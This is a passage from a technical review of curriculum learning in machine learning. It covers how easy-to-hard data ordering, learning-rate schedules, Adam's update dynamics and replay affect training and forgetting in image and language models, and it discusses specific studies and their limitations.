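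Easy-to-hard order also did best at every level of label noise from 20% to 80%. The best curricula excluded the noisy data, which some of the settings made possible. When a is 1.6, one of the values Wu and colleagues tested, a step function never adds examples to its starting pool. If b is 0.8, the model therefore trains only on the easiest 80% of the data, which is roughly the clean part when 20% of the labels are wrong. Setting b to 0.4 does the same for 60% noise. The sweep had no b of 0.6 to match 40% noise, but a smaller pool would also have excluded most of the bad labels.

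The results on photographs of food were similar. There was no significant gain in standard training, but there were significant gains after about five passes and on 310,000 images with noisy labels. The noisy-label test used only one seed.

Wu and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled data, using 142 combinations of architecture and training method, and recorded the epoch from which each network always classified a given image correctly. Networks of the same type learned the images in a similar order, though the order differed between convolutional networks (the usual design for images) and simpler fully connected ones. An easy-to-hard curriculum hardly changed that order, whereas an anti-curriculum made the network learn difficult images sooner. A network trained on shuffled data already learns the easy examples first, which may explain why easy-to-hard ordering adds so little in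 long runs.

Language models also seem to learn in a consistent order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested saved versions of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. They ranked the tasks by when each model first passed a fixed accuracy, and the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81. Models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic much later, and they mostly learned combined tasks after the component tasks. The agreement disappeared when the researchers measured each task against the model's own best score, so it depends on how learning is defined.

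### What carries over to language models

Wu and colleagues' main result does not prove that curricula can't help in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through imperfect data, so it is closer to their short and noisy runs, where curricula did help. They chose those conditions partly to imitate the training of large text models. They also warn against generalising to unlike tasks, because they used their computing budget to test many curricula rather than many kinds of task or model.

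Wu and colleagues suggest that when an image network is trained from scratch with little time or bad labels, more of the examples are hard for it, so it benefits from concentrating on the easy ones. But a pretrained language model that already solves half of its fine-tuning problems has plenty of easy examples and may have little left to learn from them. If Wu and colleagues are right, a short fine-tuning run would gain less from a curriculum than a short run from scratch.

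### Pacing in language model pretraining

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 language models from scratch on cleaned English web text. Most had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. They used six difficulty scores:

- compression ratio, which reflects how repetitive a text is
- lexical diversity, measured by an index called MTLD
- Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula
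- fertility, the average number of tokens per word
- length in tokens
- perplexity under another language model

The experiments used three scheduling strategies. Strict sorting went through a fixed dataset once, from the lowest score to the highest. Paced sampling split a larger dataset into ten difficulty groups and moved through them in turn. Interleaving divided training into ten rounds, each going from easy to hard, so easy texts returned in every round.

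Their pacing functions set how many tokens to take from each group, while those in the table above set how fast a pool grows. Linear pacing takes a tenth of all tokens from each group. Quadratic pacing takes about 24% from the hardest group and under 1% from the easiest. Inverse quadratic pacing takes about 26% from the easiest and 0.3% from the hardest. Comparing these schedules with each other or with random order therefore also compares different training data.

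With strict sorting, ordering by any one of five of the six scores beat random order for about the first 4 billion tokens, after which the advantage mostly shrank. Sorting by lexical diversity kept an advantage, and its best result was 1.8% above the baseline's. Sorting by readability, the sixth score, started out worse than random order. A high Flesch readability score means an easy text, so unless the scale was reversed before sorting in ascending order, this curriculum began with the hardest texts.

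The paper's headline claim is that curricula reach baseline performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps, but the figures near 45% are for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. The largest saving in the main experiments for fully matching that score was 41.7%, with interleaving by compression ratio. Interleaving by length also helped, but interleaving by the other four difficulty scores made no difference or did slight harm.

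Several runs peaked early and then got worse. The drop was most noticeable when texts were ordered by perplexity, and the researchers suspect that the high-perplexity texts at the end were noisy as well as difficult. Perplexity ordering worked best with inverse quadratic pacing, which nearly eliminates those texts. The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay can't have caused the drop.

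When a model peaks early, the curriculum may have helped only by postponing bad data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three runs that peaked early. They took the texts each model had seen up to its best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), shuffled them and trained a new model on them. The new models beat the baseline trained on the full data in random order, so part of the gain came from the selection of texts. But they did worse than the models that had seen the same texts in order. This is the paper's best evidence that ordering itself helps, although the comparison favours the ordered runs because the cut-off is where each of them scored highest.

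The most consistent gains came from a curriculum used only as a warm-up, followed by shuffled data. After a warm-up sorted by lexical diversity, accuracy peaked 3.5% above the baseline when training continued from the best checkpoint and 2.6% above it when training continued from the last. The advantage was 2.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and about 3.1% for a run extended to 100 billion tokens. These results fit Hacohen and Weinshall's finding that most of the benefit comes early, and switching to shuffled data avoids ending on the hardest texts. However, the warm-up settings were chosen because they had done well in earlier tests.

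Zhang and colleagues ran six of their best paced and interleaved settings three times each, and the gains held on average. The benchmarks are a bigger concern. In a hardware check, a model of the main size scored 48.9% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and 19.3% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives about 25%. Tests on which a model does no better than chance add mostly noise to an average, and gains of one to three percent are small compared with that noise.

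Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens, using the same samples in different orders. They sorted the samples by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, and by variety of verbs. The models went through the same broad phases of training in every order but spent different amounts of time in each phase. In the smaller models, random order led to unstable training and rising loss late in the run, which the curricula largely avoided. The differences between orders were smaller at 410 million parameters and remained small at 1 billion, whereas Zhang and colleagues still found gains at 1 and 3 billion.

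Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 points on average, though not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. It also changed the mix of sources over time, with more code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text late.

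## When the learning rate and optimiser work against the order

The pace of a curriculum determines how often the model sees each example, and the learning rate scales how much the model changes each time. The learning rate usually shrinks towards the end of training, so an easy-to-hard curriculum reaches its hardest examples when the updates are smallest.

### The learning rate as a weight on each example

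If a curriculum moves through five equal stages from easiest to hardest while the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, the average learning rate in the stages is 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the peak. The stages therefore receive 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4% of the learning rate summed over all training steps, so the hardest fifth of the data gets a ninth of what the easiest fifth gets. Under random order, each fifth would get about 20%, because its examples would be spread over the whole run.

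The table gives the shares for other common schedules. Cosine decay lowers the learning rate to zero along half a cosine wave. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) raises it quickly at the start, holds it constant and lowers it near the end, here over the last 20% of training. The last column combines linear decay with the growing pool described earlier, in which each stage adds a fifth of the data.

| Fifth of the data | Constant | Linear decay | Cosine decay | WSD | Growing pool, linear decay |
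|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20% | 36% | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| Second | 20% | 28% | 32% | 22% | 24% |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| Fourth | 20% | 12% | 8% | 22% | 4% |
| Hardest | 20% | 4% | 1% | 11% | 0.8% |

In the growing pool, the hardest examples make up only 4% of the draws, and all of those draws come when the learning rate is lowest.

The last examples can influence the final model more than their small share of the learning rate suggests. Each batch's gradient combines a useful average direction with random noise, and small final steps reduce the effect of that noise. Later updates can also overwrite earlier ones, which favours the last examples. The shares show that decay puts these examples at a disadvantage, but experiments are needed to find out whether that matters.

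### Data sorted by quality

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 30 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the text from lowest to highest quality, using a classifier that scores how closely a page resembles instruction data and popular explanations from an online forum. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

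| Learning rate | Random order | Worst to best | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 |
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 |
| WSD | 50.56 | 50.34 | not reported |

Putting the best data last gave an advantage of 1.57 points with a constant learning rate, 0.60 with cosine decay, and none with warmup-stable-decay (WSD). In further WSD runs, with decay lasting from 0% to 37% of training, the sorted data's advantage in validation loss shrank as the decay became longer or lowered the learning rate further.

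A constant learning rate alone does not solve the problem. The sorted run with a constant rate scored 49.37, lower than random order with WSD. The curriculum improved scores most where the rest of the training setup was weakest.

Luo and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to decay the learning rate to about a third of its peak instead of a three-hundredth. The other is to keep the learning rate constant and average the parameters of the last six checkpoints, giving more weight to the later ones. Averaging cancels much of the noise without shrinking the updates. With averaging, the model trained on sorted data scored 50.95, against 49.94 for random order with the same averaging and 50.56 for the best conventional run. Sorted data with both remedies together scored an average of 1.64 points higher than random order with standard decay.

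The gains are modest, and the tables give one score per setting with no measure of spread, so a difference of 0.22 could easily be noise. The pattern also has exceptions. On less heavily filtered web text, sorted data beat random order by 0.35 points even with the usual WSD decay. When the researchers sorted by a different quality score, the sorted run ended with a higher validation loss than the shuffled run even at a constant learning rate. They suspect this happened because they had chosen the validation texts with the first score.

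They also prove a version of the effect in a simple mathematical model. A parameter starts at distance L from its target, and the examples are evenly spaced between the two, with the best ones at the target. Each update pulls the parameter towards one example. In random order, the parameter ends up near the middle on average. In sorted order, it follows the examples towards the target, but if the learning rate decays over the last 10% of steps, it ends at roughly the average of the last 10% of examples. This is about 0.05L from the target, however many examples there are. A shorter decay, or averaging over fewer steps, makes the gap smaller.

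This model assumes that worse examples pull towards a wrong answer. That is reasonable for low-quality text, but an easy arithmetic problem with a correct solution teaches nothing false. The proof therefore supports saving good data for last, but extending it to hard data would take another argument.

### Choosing the data order and the learning rate together

The largest test of this interaction is *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026), a study with over 250 runs. It concerns mid-training, a late phase of pretraining that adds smaller and more valuable datasets. In the main experiments, the researchers took a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematics. Without changing the total amount of mathematics, they either saved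 it all for the end or brought it in earlier, mixed with web text.

When the learning rate fell throughout this phase, it was best to mix mathematics with other data in the final stage. The best tested share of mathematics in that stage was 20%, 40% or 70%, depending on how much mathematics there was in total. When the learning rate stayed constant and nothing else changed, the best choice in all three cases was to save the mathematics for a final stage of its own.

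With the smallest amount of mathematics data and full learning-rate decay, saving all the mathematics for the last tenth of training gave a final mathematics loss of 1.679, compared with 1.611 for the best mixture. The study's measure of exposure is the learning rate summed over all the mathematics tokens. By that measure, mathematics gets about 3.8 times as much exposure when spread over the second half of training as when kept for the last tenth. But exposure alone doesn't predict the loss, because it leaves out noise and the effects of later updates.

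The researchers then fixed the data schedule and varied when the decay began. In all 19 of these sweeps, the best tested option kept the learning rate at its peak when the new data came in and decayed it only over the last 10% to 40% of training on that data. This beat both a constant learning rate and a decay that began as soon as the new data arrived. For the smallest amount of mathematics data, the loss was 1.516, compared with 1.542 at a constant rate.

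The sweeps included a three-billion-parameter model of a different design and, in two cases, code instead of mathematics. The advantage in loss over starting the decay with the new data was 0.009 to 0.066. When the researchers repeated six settings with different or reordered examples, the losses typically varied by 0.002 or less. The general pattern is therefore well supported, but the best decay length is less certain where neighbouring lengths gave similar losses.

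Smaller experiments support this. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on a small amount of mathematics. They estimated that a run whose learning rate decayed throughout would need about 28 times as much mathematics data to match a run whose learning rate decayed only over the last 10%. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that raising the share of curated data over the last 10% of training gave the best score with WSD but slightly lowered the score with cosine decay. The developers suspect that the model needs time to adapt to the new mixture and that cosine decay leaves the learning rate too low for it to do so.

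### Where in training a model retains data best

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) introduces a way to measure which part of training has the strongest lasting effect on the model. The method trains a model on shuffled data, then computes the finished model's loss on every training batch in the original order. The resulting curve is L(Bₜ; θ_T), where Bₜ is the batch from step t and θ_T the final parameters. Because the batches are random samples of the same data, any consistent dip in the curve comes from when the model saw them.

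They tested whether the dip marks the best place for valuable data. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten 610-million-parameter models, each on 50 billion tokens, and put a 5-billion-token block rich in code in a different tenth of training for each model. Under all three schedules, the block helped most where the curve was lowest. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the block was before that drop, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling after it.

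The curve's shape depends mostly on the learning rate and on weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, update i contributes to the final parameters with weight cᵢ = ηᵢλ(1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ)…(1 − η_Tλ), where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the weight decay. A late update has a small weight if the learning rate is low by then, and weight decay gradually reduces the contribution of early updates. Bergsma and colleagues predict the curve's shape with 1 − c^0.5 · t^m, where t is the fraction of training completed. The factor t^m accounts for early updates also becoming less useful as the rest of the model changes. They fitted m on small models, and the predicted shapes correlated at about 0.98 with the real ones for larger models.

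Their explanation of a result from Meta's Llama 3 models shows that the effect can be extreme. Ending training on school mathematics problems greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on such problems but did not improve the 405-billion-parameter model's. The larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate close to zero, so it could hardly have learned anything from the problems. It may also have had less to learn from them.

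Weight decay shrinks earlier updates very little in fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a weight decay of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, even the first update loses at most 0.02% of its size. The weights cᵢ then follow the learning rate almost exactly, so the shares in the first table apply. If the formula also holds for fine-tuning with linear decay to zero, the best place for hard examples is at a fraction m/(m + 0.5) of the run. For m = 2 that is 80%, where the last of five equal stages would begin. But the value of m for fine-tuning is unknown, and the curve comes from shuffled data, so this is only a rough guide.

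### Tests that sort by difficulty

All these experiments concern pretraining or mid-training, and they order data by quality or subject rather than difficulty. The learning rate scales updates in the same way however the data is sorted, but a model might need more or less exposure to hard examples than to high-quality ones.

The closest test that orders data by difficulty comes from image classification. In *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, adding a fifth of the images every 20 epochs. They compared a single cosine decay of the learning rate with one that restarted at each stage, so that each new group of images was introduced at a high learning rate. The table shows ResNet-18's test accuracy.

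| Training order | Single decay | Restart at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, all data from the start | 89.20% | 88.30% |
| Random curriculum | 84.44% | 87.30% |
| Curriculum | 86.13% | 87.53% |
| Anti-curriculum | 79.94% | 86.43% |

Restarting helped all three growing pools and slightly hurt ordinary training. It also made the order matter less. The curriculum's lead over the random curriculum fell from 1.7 points to 0.2, and the anti-curriculum's deficit fell from 4.5 points to 0.9. Much of the apparent effect of order therefore came from which images arrived when the learning rate was low. Restarting closed most of the curriculum's gap to ordinary training, but ordinary training still came first under both schedules. With a second network design, the curriculum did slightly worse than the random curriculum under both schedules.

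It's less clear what happens when language models are fine-tuned. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from curricula in SFT or RLVR, but acknowledge that other learning rates might have given a different result. No published SFT experiment seems to have compared easy-to-hard with random order on the same data under several learning-rate schedules, so learning-rate decay remains a plausible but unproven reason for some null results in SFT.

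Some comparisons change the order and the learning rate together. In *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?* (2025), the peak learning rate of the curriculum falls from 1 × 10⁻⁴ in the easiest of four stages to 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the hardest. The baseline without a curriculum uses a constant rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and makes two passes through the data, while each curriculum stage makes one. Any difference between the two runs could come from the order, the learning rate or the number of passes.

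Separate training runs for each difficulty level cause a similar problem, because each new run usually restarts the learning rate schedule and resets the optimiser's state. These restarts helped in the image experiment, but they can do harm. Kotha and Liang got much better results from one continuous schedule than from separate schedules for web text and target data. They think avoiding the reset and the second warmup probably explains the improvement, though the continuous schedule also had a different decay.

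A theoretical alternative is to optimise the learning rate and the difficulty order together. In the mathematical model of *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025), the best order went from easy to hard and back to easy, and it beat both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training. A test on cluttered images gave the same ranking, but it is unknown whether this holds for language models.

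### How Adam can make a curriculum look better than it is

Learning-rate decay can hide the benefit of a curriculum. The optimiser can do the opposite and create an apparent benefit that has nothing to do with which examples come first. Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning with Adam*, traced this to the way that Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, sets the size of its updates. For each parameter, Adam does the following at every step:

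1. It updates a running average of the gradient, m = 0.9m + 0.1g, which mostly reflects the last 10 steps or so.
2. It updates a running average of the squared gradient, v = 0.999v + 0.001g², which reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps.
3. It changes the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v.

Dividing m by √v normally cancels the overall scale of the gradients. If every gradient in the run were half as large, m and √v would both halve and the updates would stay the same. But when the gradients grow during training, m adjusts faster than √v, so the updates become larger for a while.

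Suppose the gradient has been steady at 1 for a long time and then triples. Ten steps later, m is 3 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 2.30 and v is 9 − 8 × 0.999¹⁰ = 1.08, so √v is 1.04. The update is now 2.30/1.04 ≈ 2.2 times its former size, although the learning rate is unchanged.

| Steps after the gradient triples | m | √v | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.04 | 2.2 |
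| 30 | 2.92 | 1.11 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.46 | 1.2 |

Shrinking gradients have the opposite effect. If the gradient falls to a third of its former size, the updates are 0.57 times as large ten steps later, and a short fine-tuning run may finish before √v has adjusted to the new size. A curriculum can make gradients grow or shrink, because loss and length often correlate with gradient size. The optimiser's memory of earlier gradients also makes the result depend on the particular shuffle, even without a curriculum.

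Weber and colleagues discovered the effect while studying commentaries, a method in which a second network learns to give each training example a weight between 0 and 1. The learned weights looked like a sensible curriculum. They were small and selective at first, then became larger and more even. On a language task, examples with a low loss got more weight early on. Models trained with these weights learned faster.

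To test whether it mattered which examples got which weights, the researchers replaced every weight in a batch with the batch's average. This removed the differences between examples in a batch and kept only the overall rise in the weights. On CIFAR-10, the models learned just as fast as before. Simple schedules that raised the weight of every example over time also sped up learning. Lowering the weight over time slowed learning, and a constant weight of 0.5 made no difference.

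They then set both of Adam's decay factors to 0.99, so that m and v weighted past steps in the same way. m can then never exceed √v, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. In the example above, the update after ten steps would be 0.9 times the old size instead of 2.2 times. In the real runs, the enlarged updates and the advantage of the learned weights both disappeared. Together with the averaging test, this is strong evidence that the gain came from the optimiser and not from the choice of examples.

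To test an ordinary curriculum, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They sorted the data either by length or by the loss of a model already fine-tuned on the task, and the growing pool started with the first 30%. They used two learning rates, 4 × 10⁻⁶, which was too low, and 2 × 10⁻⁵, the best for the task. The table shows validation accuracy after 750 updates and at the end of training.

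| Learning rate | Order | After 750 updates | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Random order | 77.8% | 88.2% |
| Too low | Curriculum by length | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Too low | Curriculum by loss | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Tuned | Random order | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| Tuned | Curriculum by length | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Tuned | Curriculum by loss | 79.5% | 90.0% |

At the low learning rate, both curricula were 5 to 6 points ahead after 750 updates, but random order had caught up by the end. At the tuned rate, random order was ahead early and finished level with the loss-based curriculum. It reached 87.6% after 750 updates, which neither curriculum did at either learning rate. Here too, equal decay factors removed the curricula's early advantage.

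Weber and colleagues conclude that well-tuned Adam without a curriculum always did better. That is too strong for the final scores, since 90.1% and 90.0% are effectively a tie, and the early score of the curriculum by loss at the tuned rate varied by almost 10 points between runs. The detailed results for ordinary curricula also come from one small classification task, so the size of the effect could be quite different when a large model learns to write out solutions. But in this experiment, a researcher who tried only the low learning rate and stopped early would have reported a clear gain from easy-to-hard ordering, when a higher learning rate alone would have produced a larger one.

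## When training on hard examples damages easier skills

A curriculum that trains on one difficulty level at a time stops showing the model easy examples long before training ends. Later updates change parameters that the easy skills may also depend on, and no easy examples remain to correct the damage. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier skills forgetting. It is less likely when the curriculum adds harder examples to a growing pool, because the model keeps training on easy examples until the last step.

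### What one hard step does to an easy skill

Let Lᵢ be the average loss on difficulty level i and gᵢ its gradient. A plain gradient step on level j moves the parameters from w to w − ηgⱼ, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters:

ΔLᵢ ≈ gᵢ · (−ηgⱼ) = −η(gᵢ · gⱼ)

The inner product gᵢ · gⱼ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Training on level j lowers the loss on level i if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the first case transfer and the second interference. Neither can occur if the two levels rely on separate parameters, because the inner product is then zero.

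Ding and Ye compare this effect with what level i would gain from a step of its own, which lowers its loss by η(gᵢ · gᵢ). They call the ratio Relative Transfer:

Re(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ)

A value of 1 means a training step on level j helps level i as much as a step on level i itself. A value between 0 and 1 means it helps less, and a negative value means it harms level i.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of its loss on the easy level is (1, 0). At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the easy level lowers that loss by 0.1. The table shows how a step on the hard level changes the easy level's loss.

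| Hard gradient | Inner product | Relative Transfer | Change in easy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| (−0.3, 2) | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.03 |

Both hard gradients mainly change the second parameter, but at this point only their much smaller change to the first parameter affects the easy level.

The ratio also depends on the gradients' lengths. With the hard gradient (0.5, 2), an easy step improves the hard level only 0.5/4.25 = 0.12 times as much as a hard step would. If the model has nearly mastered the easy level and the easy gradient has shrunk to (0.1, 0), the Relative Transfer from hard to easy is 5 with the same hard gradient. A high value can therefore mean that the model has little left to learn at the easy level.

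### Three tasks with three different winners

Ding and Ye used this measure to explain why curricula work on some tasks and not others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. The tasks were Sudoku, arithmetic word problems from the synthetic dataset iGSM, and programming problems from KodCode. Sudoku and KodCode had 800 training examples in four difficulty levels, and iGSM had 1,000 in five. Every schedule had the same training budget.

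The curriculum went through the levels from easy to hard. The mix followed the same stages but replaced half of each stage's examples with random draws from all levels. There were four levels, so the last stage of the mix had about 62.5% of its examples from the hardest level and 12.5% from each other level. The table shows the final accuracy.

| Task | Curriculum | Mix with half replay | Random order |
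|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| iGSM | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| KodCode | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 |

The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay can't explain the pattern. Ding and Ye attribute it to how much training on the hardest level helps with the others, which varies by task. In the last stage of the curriculum, Relative Transfer from the hardest Sudoku puzzles to the easier ones was consistently strong. The model could train on hard puzzles alone and still improve on easy ones. Transfer was much weaker on iGSM and KodCode, where the model needed to keep training on earlier levels.

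### An adaptive sampler

If this explanation is right, the amount of replay should depend on the transfer. Ding and Ye built a sampler that recalculates Relative Transfer every 25 steps, using eight examples from each level, and then sets the proportions as follows:

1. It finds the levels that get a Relative Transfer below 0.5 from the current level and averages their values.
2. It passes the average through an S-shaped function to get the current level's share of the draws. Stronger transfer means a larger share.
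3. It divides the rest among the levels found in step 1, weighting each by exp(−λ · Re), so that the levels with the least transfer get the most replay.
4. If transfer between the current level and a harder one is above 0.85, it moves some of the current level's share to the harder one.

For example, if the current level gets 60% of the draws and two easier levels have Relative Transfers of 0.4 and 0.1, then with λ = 2 the easier levels get about 14% and 26% of the draws, respectively.

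The sampler scored 0.231 on Sudoku, 0.428 on iGSM and 0.619 on KodCode, beating the best fixed schedule on each task by 2.6, 3.8 and 1.2 percentage points. On Sudoku it moved quickly to the harder levels, while on KodCode it kept replaying a lot of earlier material. It also scored highest with three larger models on Sudoku and iGSM. Most gains were between 2 and 6 points, but Llama 3.2-3B went from 0.673 to 0.875 on iGSM.

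Replay seems to work better when it is targeted. When the researchers spread it evenly over the selected levels, accuracy fell to 0.390 on iGSM, the same as with the simple mix, and to 0.589 on KodCode, lower than with random order.

### How well the explanation holds up

The differences between the fixed schedules are small, and Ding and Ye report no random seeds or error bars. They tested on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles but only 200 problems each from iGSM and KodCode. With 200 problems, a score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The mix beat the curriculum by eight problems on iGSM, and random order led by about five on KodCode, so either result could be chance. On Sudoku, the curriculum beat random order by 4.1 points, more than twice the standard error of 1.7, but that error reflects only the choice of test puzzles and leaves out variation between training runs. Scores such as 0.353 and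 0.607 don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 200, so they are presumably averages of several evaluations or runs that the paper doesn't describe.

The sampler's lead on KodCode is especially sensitive to its threshold settings. The sampler scored 0.603 with the replay threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 0.598 with the other threshold at 0.55 instead of 0.85, both below random order. The 20-point gain for Llama is far too large to be test noise and is the best evidence for the method, although it may also come from a single run.

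The paper also describes transfer on iGSM and KodCode as weak, not negative, which means that the easy levels improve slowly rather than get worse. It gives overall accuracy but not accuracy by level, so it doesn't show whether the curriculum made the model forget anything. Strong transfer explains why the Sudoku curriculum did no damage, but explaining why it beat random order requires a further assumption, such as that hard puzzles teach more per step.

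The formula describes one small step. Suppose the easy loss is half the squared distance from the origin and the parameters are at (1, 0), which gives the easy gradient (1, 0) from the example. One step of 0.1 along the hard gradient (0.5, 2) lowers the easy loss by 0.03, where the formula predicts 0.05. After five such steps, the formula predicts a total fall of 0.25 if the gradients aren't recalculated, but the loss has risen by 0.28. The second parameter, which added nothing to the easy loss at the start, has moved far enough from zero to outweigh the improvement from the first. Recalculating every 25 steps helps, but a measurement from the last stage can't explain the whole run.

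The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Ding and Ye trained with AdamW. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives a more general version, −η(gᵢ · u), where u is the direction the optimiser takes. The two versions can give opposite signs. If the easy gradient is (1, −0.3) and the hard gradient is (0.5, 2), their inner product is −0.1, which predicts harm. But with steady gradients, Adam rescales the hard step to about (1, 1), and the inner product becomes 0.7, which predicts a benefit.

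Estimating the gradients from eight examples also biases the ratio towards zero, because random noise in gᵢ tends to cancel out of gᵢ · gⱼ but enlarges gᵢ · gᵢ. If the noise in the averaged gradient is as large as the gradient itself, the estimate is about half the true value. A task with varied examples, such as programming, could therefore appear to have weaker transfer than one with uniform examples, such as Sudoku.

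Three tasks are too few to establish a relationship, since Sudoku differs from the other two in many ways besides transfer. The ranking of schedules can also change within a single task. When the model trained on its own answers, with difficulty based on its own accuracy, the curriculum beat random order on KodCode by 0.347 to 0.335.

### Forgetting between difficulty levels

Kordi and colleagues also found that accuracy on easy questions fell after training on the hardest BBH questions. This is consistent with negative transfer, though they did not train on easy questions first.

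The most direct test of staged training is by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*. They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH and a set of Chinese school problems, one level at a time. Over four runs per setting, average accuracy at the end of training was 0.5% to 2.4% lower, in relative terms, than the average measured just after each level.

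That is very little forgetting, but training hardly changed the models. The learning rates were between 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, because higher ones sharply reduced accuracy at every level. The experiment also has no random-order baseline, so it can't show whether the curriculum was worse than shuffling.

Yang and colleagues argue that some forgetting is unavoidable. In their mathematical model, each difficulty level has its own best parameter setting. Staged training ends close to the best setting for the last level, while joint training would settle on a compromise. For example, if the best setting is 0 for the easy level and 1 for the hard level, and the hard loss is three times as steep, the compromise is 0.75.

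Training on hard examples need not damage easier skills if a single set of weights can solve every level of difficulty. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a model with enough spare capacity should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data. In its test, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Mixing in examples that the model had generated itself eliminated the forgetting. These are toy tasks, but the result suggests that forgetting often comes from missing data rather than from a conflict between skills.

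Comparisons of staged and mixed SFT disagree. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) used some problems with full written reasoning and some with none. Training on the problems with reasoning last partly overwrote what the model had learned from the others. Mixed training scored lower than staged training at first, but higher after a further stage of RLVR. The two kinds of data differed in format rather than difficulty, so these results apply only partly to easy-to-hard ordering. Within RLVR, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that uniform mixing beat three easy-to-hard blocks, and three blocks beat six.

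By contrast, *Learning What to Learn* (2026) reports that small models did best on average when they trained on medium and then hard problems. Mixed data generally gave weaker results, and hard problems alone gave the weakest. The score was pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so it could stay high even if a skill had become less reliable. *Progressive Mastery* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also reports that training in strictly separate stages beat uniform training. But its method added hints to the hardest problems and discarded those the model still couldn't solve, so the gain may not come from the order.

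### How much replay is enough

Relative Transfer (Re) gives a rough estimate of how much easy replay is needed. If a share r of each batch is easy replay and the rest is hard, the effect on the easy level, relative to an all-easy batch, is (1 − r) · Re + r. The easy loss stops rising when r reaches −Re/(1 − Re), which is 23% for Re = −0.3 and about 5% for Re = −0.05. If Re is positive, the easy level won't get worse even without replay.

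Smaller shares of replay can still limit the damage, because the easy gradient usually grows as the skill deteriorates. In the harmful example above, 10% replay is too little at first, so the easy loss rises. But if the hard gradient stays the same, the easy loss stops rising once the easy gradient has grown from 1 to 2.7.

Experiments on sequences of unrelated tasks are consistent with this. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn, including stance detection, meeting summaries and Python code. The table shows the average number of points the model lost on earlier tasks, over three seeds.

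| Replay | Original answers | The model's own best answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.93 | – |
| 1% | 4.27 | 2.29 |
| 2% | 3.89 | 1.71 |
| 5% | 3.53 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.65 |

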